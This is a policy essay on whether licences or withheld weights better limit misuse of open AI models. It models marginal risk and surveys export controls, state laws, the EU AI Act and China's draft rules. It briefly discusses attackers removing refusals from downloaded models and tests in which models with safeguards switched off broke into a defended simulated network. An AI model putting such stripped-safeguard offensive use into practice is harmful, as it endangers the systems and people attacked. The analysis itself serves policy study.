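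Like Cobalt Strike, agentic frameworks such as ARTEX began as tools for security professionals. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts. Some of those presumably belong to professionals testing their own or their clients' systems, so the count does not measure criminal use. A framework needs a model, which an attacker can run privately, rent from a host or reach through a reseller's false accounts.

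An attacker who uses Kimi K3 or MiniMax M3 breaks the model's licence, but one who uses a DeepSeek model under the MIT licence does not. The claim that hackers ignore this difference is only an inference, because no one appears to have published a count, by licence, of the models criminals use.

The NCSC's finding is also only a general one about what attackers use, and does not give the shares that rely on open models or buy resold access. Data from providers cannot fill this gap because it covers only people who use their servers. Anthropic could study the accounts it had banned for hacking, but someone who runs DeepSeek on a rented machine appears in no company's figures. Published cases therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

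If every developer had kept its weights, these attackers would have depended on resellers or stolen accounts, which providers can close. That would have made attacks more expensive and less reliable but would not have stopped them, since the NCSC lists resellers alongside open models as a current source. The attackers also did not need the best models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

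Open weights are more useful than hosted models to some states. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of developing their own. A hosted model would give them less freedom to do this, and the provider might see their data. In 2025 the NCSC had already predicted that most threat groups would use or adapt existing commercial and open-source models, and that capable open releases would probably make it easier to build specialised tools.

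### A simple model of the steps

A formula can help to compare the two controls:

M = N × a × (1 − d) × r × s

N is the number of people who would like to misuse a model, a is the share of them who can get it, and d is the share of those whom the licence deters. Of the people who remain, r is the share who can run the model, and s is the share of those who gain real ability from it. M is the number of people who can do harm that they could not have done without the model.

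As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, half of them could run it, and it would meaningfully increase the abilities of a tenth of that half.

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights and the licence deters nobody | 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 50 |
| Anyone can download the weights and the licence deters 5% | 1,000 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 47.5 |
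| The developer keeps the weights and 1% of the group get a copy anyway | 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5 |

The licence prevents 2.5 cases and withholding the weights prevents 49.5. To do as well, the licence would have to deter 99% of would-be misusers. Halving any of the shares in the formula has the same effect, so the formula favours neither control. The difference comes from assuming that a licence deters few would-be misusers, while a developer can keep its weights from almost all of them. The record supports the first part of this assumption better than the second, since Meta kept LLaMA from the public for only a week.

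A leak would bring the third result back up to 50. If the chance of a leak is one in ten, the expected number is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.45. On these numbers, keeping the weights private is better than relying on the licence unless the chance of a leak is above about 95%.

### Where the model misleads

The formula multiplies averages, which assumes that the people a licence deters are typical of the group, but they are likely to be the least determined. In the example, the licence deters 50 people, and 50 people could do real harm with the model. The licence would prevent all of the harm if these were the same people, and none of it if the two groups did not overlap. The ChatBIT and cybercrime cases suggest that the truth is much closer to no overlap.

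The same problem affects the estimate for closed weights. The ten people who get a copy anyway might include a state's hackers, who are also the most able to use it. If all ten could run the model and gain real ability from it, the result would be 10 instead of 0.5. That is still far below 47.5, but one intelligence service can do more harm than many fraudsters, so a developer that considered only the number of people would underestimate the danger.

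A licence can also reduce r, the share able to run the model. Many people cannot run a large model themselves and need a host, and law-abiding hosts respect commercial clauses. If a ban on commercial hosting lowered r from 0.5 to 0.4, the result would fall from 50 to 40, a larger effect than the 5% deterrence. The clause would have this effect even if it had nothing to do with safety and no misuser read it. The effect shrinks if a host that ignores the licence appears, and it is absent for small models that run on a laptop. Kimi K3's terms have had little of this effect because Moonshot wants large hosts to sell the model.

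Restrictive terms may slow the spread of tools as well. Much of the software that makes a model easy to use comes from hobbyists and companies, who may prefer a model they can build on freely. A restricted model might then have fewer guides, ready-made applications and scaled-down versions, so fewer criminals would manage to run it. The evidence for this is weak. FLUX.1 [dev] had a non-commercial licence, yet people published scores of tutorials on fine-tuning such models, and within months Flux became popular for making deepfakes.

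The formula also leaves out hosted access to a closed model. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people try the hosted service, that its safeguards stop 90% of them, and that the model adds real ability for a tenth of the rest. That adds five cases to the 0.5 from copied weights, for a total of 5.5. If the safeguards stopped only 20%, there would be 40 cases from the hosted service. A closed service with no safeguards could be worse than an open release, because all 1,000 people could use it without special hardware. That would produce 100 cases, twice the figure for downloadable weights. Keeping the weights lets the provider refuse people, and the benefit depends on how well it does so.

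Finally, s counts only people who gain an ability, whereas the attackers the NCSC described mostly gained speed and persistence. If a criminal who used to attack ten companies a month can now attack a hundred, the harm increases but M stays the same.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Meta made a marginal-risk argument in its statement about ChatBIT. Withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally good one.

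Suppose one open model is already public and enables 50 people to do harm. Releasing a second model that is equally good and equally easy to run would not add to that number, so its developer would prevent no harm by withholding it or attaching a strict licence.

If the second model is a little better, so that s is 0.12 instead of 0.1, releasing it raises the total to 60. If the developer keeps the weights and 1% of the group get a copy anyway, the total is 50.1. Keeping the weights prevents 9.9 cases, compared with 49.5 when there was no alternative. A licence that deterred 5% of the group from using the second model would prevent only half a case, because those people could still use the first.

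The marginal-risk argument is strong for ordinary cybercrime because attackers already have models that are good enough. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, acknowledges that open models are now "extremely useful" for various hacking tasks. It cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released in late January 2026. The evaluation found that, on structured cybersecurity tasks, Kimi was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models released about two months earlier. Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. Withholding a model of Kimi's quality today would do little to hinder a gang, which could use one of several better open models.

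The argument that another open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available can mislead if the models differ in something that matters to misusers. Stable Diffusion had been publicly available for about two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. Flux produced better images and was easy to customise, and uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped that month. In the closer study of the two families, deepfake variants of Flux had 721,705 downloads on Civitai by about the end of the year, nearly as many as the 759,049 for Stable Diffusion since 2022. Civitai was also growing, so Flux may not have caused the whole increase, but the speed of the change suggests that its release contributed.

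The fair comparison is between a model and the best alternative a criminal could use for the same purpose. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, not the filtered closed models that Moonshot emphasised.

Small additions can also accumulate. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds ten cases, the total rises from 50 to 100, though each release adds little. Withholding any one model would prevent about ten cases, but withholding all five would prevent 50. A single developer's estimate of marginal risk is therefore a poor guide to what an industry or a government should do.

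The case for keeping weights private is strongest when a model is far ahead of anything public. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes UK AI Security Institute tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results are a reasonable guide to what someone holding the weights could do. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the tests did not show the models could evade a capable security team. Even so, a criminal with these weights would have a capability that no open model is known to offer.

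### The arguments on each side

People who want developers to keep powerful models closed can point out that withholding the weights, unlike a licence, works on someone who is anonymous, abroad and willing to break the law. A provider that has kept the weights can also add a filter or withdraw the model if it finds it has underestimated a danger. The deepfake record is good evidence for this view, because the abuse depends on people modifying the model privately, and Stability AI can no longer prevent that.

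Those who favour open releases can reply that most of the documented harm did not depend on any one developer's decision. The PLA had Chinese models, and the hackers described by the NCSC could buy resold access. A closed model also gives its provider great power over honest users, as customers found when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. Hospitals and small companies can use open models to find weaknesses in their own systems without sending private data to anyone. The formula leaves out these benefits, so even a correct estimate of 49.5 prevented cases would not settle whether a release was a mistake.

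A more modest argument for licences is that developers who have already decided to publish their weights lose nothing by forbidding sexual deepfakes. But the record contains no clear case in which a licence stopped someone who already had the weights and intended to do harm. Such cases would be hard to find, since people who obey a licence rarely leave evidence of what they might otherwise have done.

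How much misuse a developer can prevent by withholding its weights depends mostly on how far its model is ahead of the open alternatives and on whether the misuse requires changing the model. Someone writing phishing emails needs only an adequate model, and many laptops already have one. Someone making deepfakes of a classmate needs an image model that they can fine-tune, and such models are also public. In both cases, developers made the most important release decisions years ago. OpenAI's decision about the Astra weights is different because criminals cannot yet download an equivalent model.

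## How laws and regulators treat licences and weights

Governments have begun to regulate who may receive a model's weights, how developers must guard them and what people may do with a model. Some of these rules depend on the wording of the developer's licence.

### The American export rule on weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the list of technologies that need an export licence. The new entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered models that took 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts this at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the entry largely covered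 models that did not exist yet.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country. An exception covered companies based in 18 trusted places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Elsewhere, BIS would normally refuse a licence, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

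BIS chose to control the weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, and because a thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere instantly. The rule therefore governed where companies stored weights and put no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an app or API. This approach made sense as a protection against theft, because a model on a well-guarded server is hard to steal however many people use it.

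The rule did not cover weights that a developer had "published". Under US export law, technology is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A company would have needed a licence to put a powerful closed model in its own data centre in India, but not to post the same weights on Hugging Face, where anyone in India or China could have downloaded them.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain the spread of weights once they are published. That is a good reason not to control a model that is already public, but it does not explain why a developer should be free to publish a new one. To justify that freedom, BIS relied on NTIA's 2024 report, which had advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

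Whether a model counts as "published" depends partly on its licence's terms for sharing, but not on its terms for use. A ban on weapons work would not have disqualified a model from the exemption, but a ban on redistribution might have. AlphaFold 3 would presumably not have qualified, because its terms forbid sharing the weights outside the recipient's organisation. MiniMax M2.7 is a harder case, because people may share it only for non-commercial purposes. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats every open-weight model as exempt, which is clearly right for models under an MIT licence but less certain for M2.7.

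The rule also loosened as open models improved. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that 4E091 did not cover any model that took less computing power to train than the most advanced published one. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold would have tripled to that level, and the rule would no longer have covered closed models below it. Companies could also have modified an open model without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model took, whichever was higher. In this example the limit would have been 7.5 × 10²⁵.

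This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, since a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But training compute is only a rough measure of danger. V4.1-Flash, for example, is better at hacking than the much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### From weights to computing power

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance deadlines, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS called this a rescission but did not remove the rule's text. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule legally remained in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. In July 2026 the National Law Review warned that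 Commerce could start enforcing 4E091 again without notice.

BIS finally deleted the entry in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American export law therefore no longer has a general control on the weights of advanced models, whether closed or open. The government can still act against a particular company by letter, as it did against Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In that case it relied on rules about military and intelligence users, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat an AI model as subject to those rules.

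Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. That is roughly 760 NVIDIA H100s, which score about 15,800 each. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train models for such companies.

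Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 chips, so a Chinese company could run more than 20 copies of K3 on rented chips abroad without reaching the limit. Training a new model of K3's scale would take far more chips. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the development of the next Chinese model than to preventing misuse of existing ones, and it does not affect a fraud gang in a country without an embargo.

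BIS may have exceeded its authority, because the rule departs from the bureau's earlier advice that providing remote computing is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. BIS (2026) defends the rule as a way to stop people from getting round existing chip controls through data centres in third countries. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

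BIS has also attached conditions about weights to chip sales. In January 2026 it allowed some sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, case by case, if buyers met nine conditions. According to the National Law Review, one condition is that cloud companies promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips. Like a developer enforcing a licence, BIS would have to find out about a breach before it could act, though it can also refuse to approve more chips.

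### Guarding weights in California and New York

California and New York regulate how developers protect weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders.

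Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including any theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury. If an intelligence service stole a model and used it for a year without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. The state would probably hear of a theft only after the best time to limit the damage had passed.

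New York's legislature passed a stricter version of this idea, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights within 72 hours if the incident gave evidence of a greater risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act kept the 72-hour deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.

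These laws focus on securing the weights, which is the most important control against theft. The California duty covers only "unreleased" weights, however, so a developer no longer has to guard a model's weights after publishing them. SB 53 requires developers to disclose any general restrictions on a model's use when they release it, but does not require them to impose any.

The California AI Transparency Act relies much more on licences. Since August 2026 it has required companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in what the generators produce. If such a company licenses its generator, the contract must require the licensee to keep the marking function. If the company learns that a licensee has removed the function, it must end the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the generator.

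A licence term against removing a generator's marks works when a studio pays for the generator under an ordinary contract and would lose its supplier if it broke the term. When anyone can download the model, the term is as hard to enforce as any other. The MIT licence does not include a termination procedure.

California has since added a rule for sites that let Californians download a generator's weights or code. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generator that does not mark its output. Hugging Face could comply by deleting such a model, but a site outside California's jurisdiction could keep offering it.

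### The European Union's open-source test

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of general-purpose models if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

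Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence qualifies only if it lets people use, modify and share the model without payment. It does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Developers may ask for credit and may include reasonable, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

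On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, M2.7 fails because of its non-commercial clause. Kimi K3 fails because large hosts need a separate agreement, and GLM-5.3's "security review" would probably disqualify it for the same reason, although Zhipu calls it a safety measure. Llama's 700-million-user threshold is the kind of clause the Commission had in mind. A RAIL-style licence with a narrow list of dangerous uses might pass, even though the Open Source Initiative would not call it open source. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

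Suppose a Canadian developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ calculations and publishes it on Hugging Face. The table compares the developer's duties if it publishes the weights under the MIT licence with its duties if it publishes the same weights for non-commercial use only.

| Duty under the AI Act | MIT licence | Non-commercial licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
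| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |

A gang that wants to write phishing emails can download the same file and remove the same refusals whether the licence is non-commercial or more permissive. Yet the developer has more duties under the non-commercial licence. This would make no sense if the lighter duties were meant to reflect lower risk.

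The EU AI Act waives some duties for open-source models. These duties are mostly about supplying information, and a developer that publishes its model already supplies much of it. The EU also wants to encourage research and competition. Checking the licence is a sensible way to tell whether other companies can build products on the model, since a non-commercial licence prevents this. Problems arise only if someone reads the exemption as a judgement that open-source models are safe.

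The Act's test for dangerous models does not depend on the licence. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the Canadian developer had used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, it would have had these duties under either licence.

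Kimi K3 probably crosses this threshold. Pretraining takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for the earlier K2. Training after pretraining adds more calculations. DeepSeek's MIT licence would not help V4-Pro either if its training passed the threshold.

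The duty to secure weights is hard to apply to open models, whose weights are published. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, and those who sign commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code also exempts a model from the security commitments if a more capable model is already available for download. The American rule used the same reasoning, but BIS compared how much computing went into the models instead of what they can do. Capabilities are a more direct measure of the danger but are harder to compare, since one model can be better than another at hacking and worse at biology.

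### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives other open-source exports a simplified licensing procedure.

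Under this draft, a Chinese company would need approval to install a restricted closed model in a data centre in Singapore, but a customer in Singapore could use the same model on a server in China without a permit. The draft is closer to America's abandoned 4E091 than to the letter that cut off Fable 5, because it controls custody of the weights but not hosted access.

The draft differs from 4E091 in how it treats future open releases. Under 4E091, an American developer could have published any model without a licence. The draft would exempt a Chinese developer's earlier releases, such as Kimi K3, but the next one would apparently have to go through the simplified procedure. If approval were automatic, as Brand and Lambert read the draft, this would be little more than registration. But the state could later tighten the procedure, which would apply before release, when the state could still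 keep the weights from spreading. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes this argument about the whole proposal in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concluding that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is "making clear that it can".

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Commercial and strategic aims matter too. On Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, Kendra Schaefer discussed how officials weighed competitiveness, security risk and control of the technology in July talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. President Xi Jinping had just renewed China's public commitment to open-source AI. The draft would apply the same procedure to an MIT-licensed model as to one whose licence bans a long list of harmful uses.

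### How a commercial clause helps a government

A commercial clause can give a foreign government power over a model that it would not have under a permissive licence. Webster and Xu made this point about K3's agreements with large hosts. Their argument depends on a gap in American sanctions, which rest mainly on a law that lets the president block dealings with foreign parties but exempts the exchange of information, such as books and films. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, has argued that the courts might treat a download of open weights as exempt. He thinks it is unclear whether the government could ban people from using a free model.

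A paid agreement with Moonshot is much harder to describe as an exchange of information. Webster and Xu write, "With revenue comes regulability", but say they are not arguing for or against such restrictions. Sanctions are a real possibility, since Trivium reported in July that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had floated them over distillation.

Sanctions on Moonshot would affect K3's users unevenly. Amazon would have to stop offering the model. A start-up with $19 million in revenue, or a manufacturer that uses K3 internally, could argue that it had only downloaded information, because it has no separate agreement with Moonshot. The government might reply that accepting even a public licence from a sanctioned company counts as dealing with it, and it is unclear who would win. A fraud gang would keep using the model despite the sanctions.

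The large hosts are therefore the companies most exposed to sanctions. They are also the best placed to stop misuse, and if sanctions were imposed, some of their customers would move to smaller hosts that nobody supervises. Sanctions would be more effective at reducing Moonshot's income, which could slow its next model or persuade it to drop the clause. A developer that wants to avoid the effects of sanctions would do better to combine an MIT licence with a paid API, as DeepSeek does.

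### Controlling release, hosts or harmful use

One policy is to regulate the decision to publish model weights, mainly because nobody can recall them afterwards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for evidence before each step towards openness, and a government could make this a legal requirement for the most capable models. Such a rule would apply equally to models under MIT and non-commercial licences.

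The main objection to a ban on publishing weights is that one country can control only its own developers. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but this suggests that an American ban would leave many users with good alternatives. A ban would do more if American developers were about to release a model far ahead of the Chinese ones, but they would then have the least commercial reason to publish its weights. A government would also have to decide before release which models are dangerous, based on either training compute, which is a poor guide, or tests, which take time and can miss abilities that further training brings out.

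Another policy is to regulate what people need to use weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control after publication but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hosts are one possible chokepoint, because few people can run a model the size of K3 themselves. A government could require hosts to check customers' identities, watch for signs of attacks and keep records. Unlike Moonshot's clause, such a law could apply to small hosts and would not depend on the developer's wish to be paid.

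Regulators can also control computing power, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to do in November. Both kinds of control weaken as models become easier to run, and companies in other countries can sell access without following American rules. Customer checks would also be expensive for small hosts, which might leave the market to a few large companies.

Henderson and Lemley prefer laws against harmful conduct itself. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is one such law. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutions under the Act, like San Francisco's lawsuit over fake nudes, do not depend on a licence, and the Act puts no new duties on honest users of Stable Diffusion.

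Such laws apply mostly after the harm is done, and they work only if the police can find and punish the offender. They are a reasonable way to deal with fraud and fake nudes, because most offenders fear arrest and each crime has a limited number of victims. They are a weak defence against a foreign intelligence service or someone planning to release a virus. People who worry mainly about biological weapons therefore tend to want controls before a model is released, while people who worry mainly about fraud or harassment have less reason to want them.

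The remaining position, which the Trump administration has mostly taken, is to leave open weights unrestricted. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wanted the United States to export open-weight models rather than ban them. On this view, if American developers stop publishing weights, the world will build on Chinese models instead, and users will be no safer. BIS under Biden also thought that advanced AI could bring large benefits abroad, in medicine, education and climate modelling, but it wanted controls on the strongest closed models.

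The same position has led to odd results. Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* reports that a voluntary testing scheme, which the White House presented to companies in August 2026, leaves out open-weight models, while developers of closed models face 30-day federal reviews. If the purpose is to find dangerous abilities before the public gets them, this is backwards, because developers cannot correct open models after release. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to avoid slowing American open models while Chinese ones remain outside the scheme.

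### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that required permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish some encryption programs online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. A federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled in 1999 that his program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

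Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them directly. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright raise a similar difficulty, since a file that no human wrote looks less like its publisher's expression. However, people often publish data that no human wrote, and the Supreme Court said in a 2011 case about pharmacy records that creating and sharing information is speech. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work.

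Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship, holding that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove that the film is unprotected. A licensing office for weights could follow similar rules, with short deadlines and a duty to show why a particular model is dangerous. This would make it harder for officials to block a model because they disliked its political answers. It would also mean that a release might go ahead when the evidence was uncertain, which is a serious drawback if the office is worried that a new model could help someone make biological weapons.

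The First Amendment objection is much weaker against other controls. A rule that hosts must check their customers does not stop anyone from publishing a model, and a law against fraud punishes conduct that the amendment does not protect. A requirement to secure unreleased weights restricts only people who have no right to publish them.

As of early December 2026, no general federal rule requires an American developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights, whatever its licence. The export control entry that came closest to such a rule exempted published models and has since been removed. Congress has not passed the bill on remote access. BIS issued a rule without waiting for the bill and is still taking comments on it.
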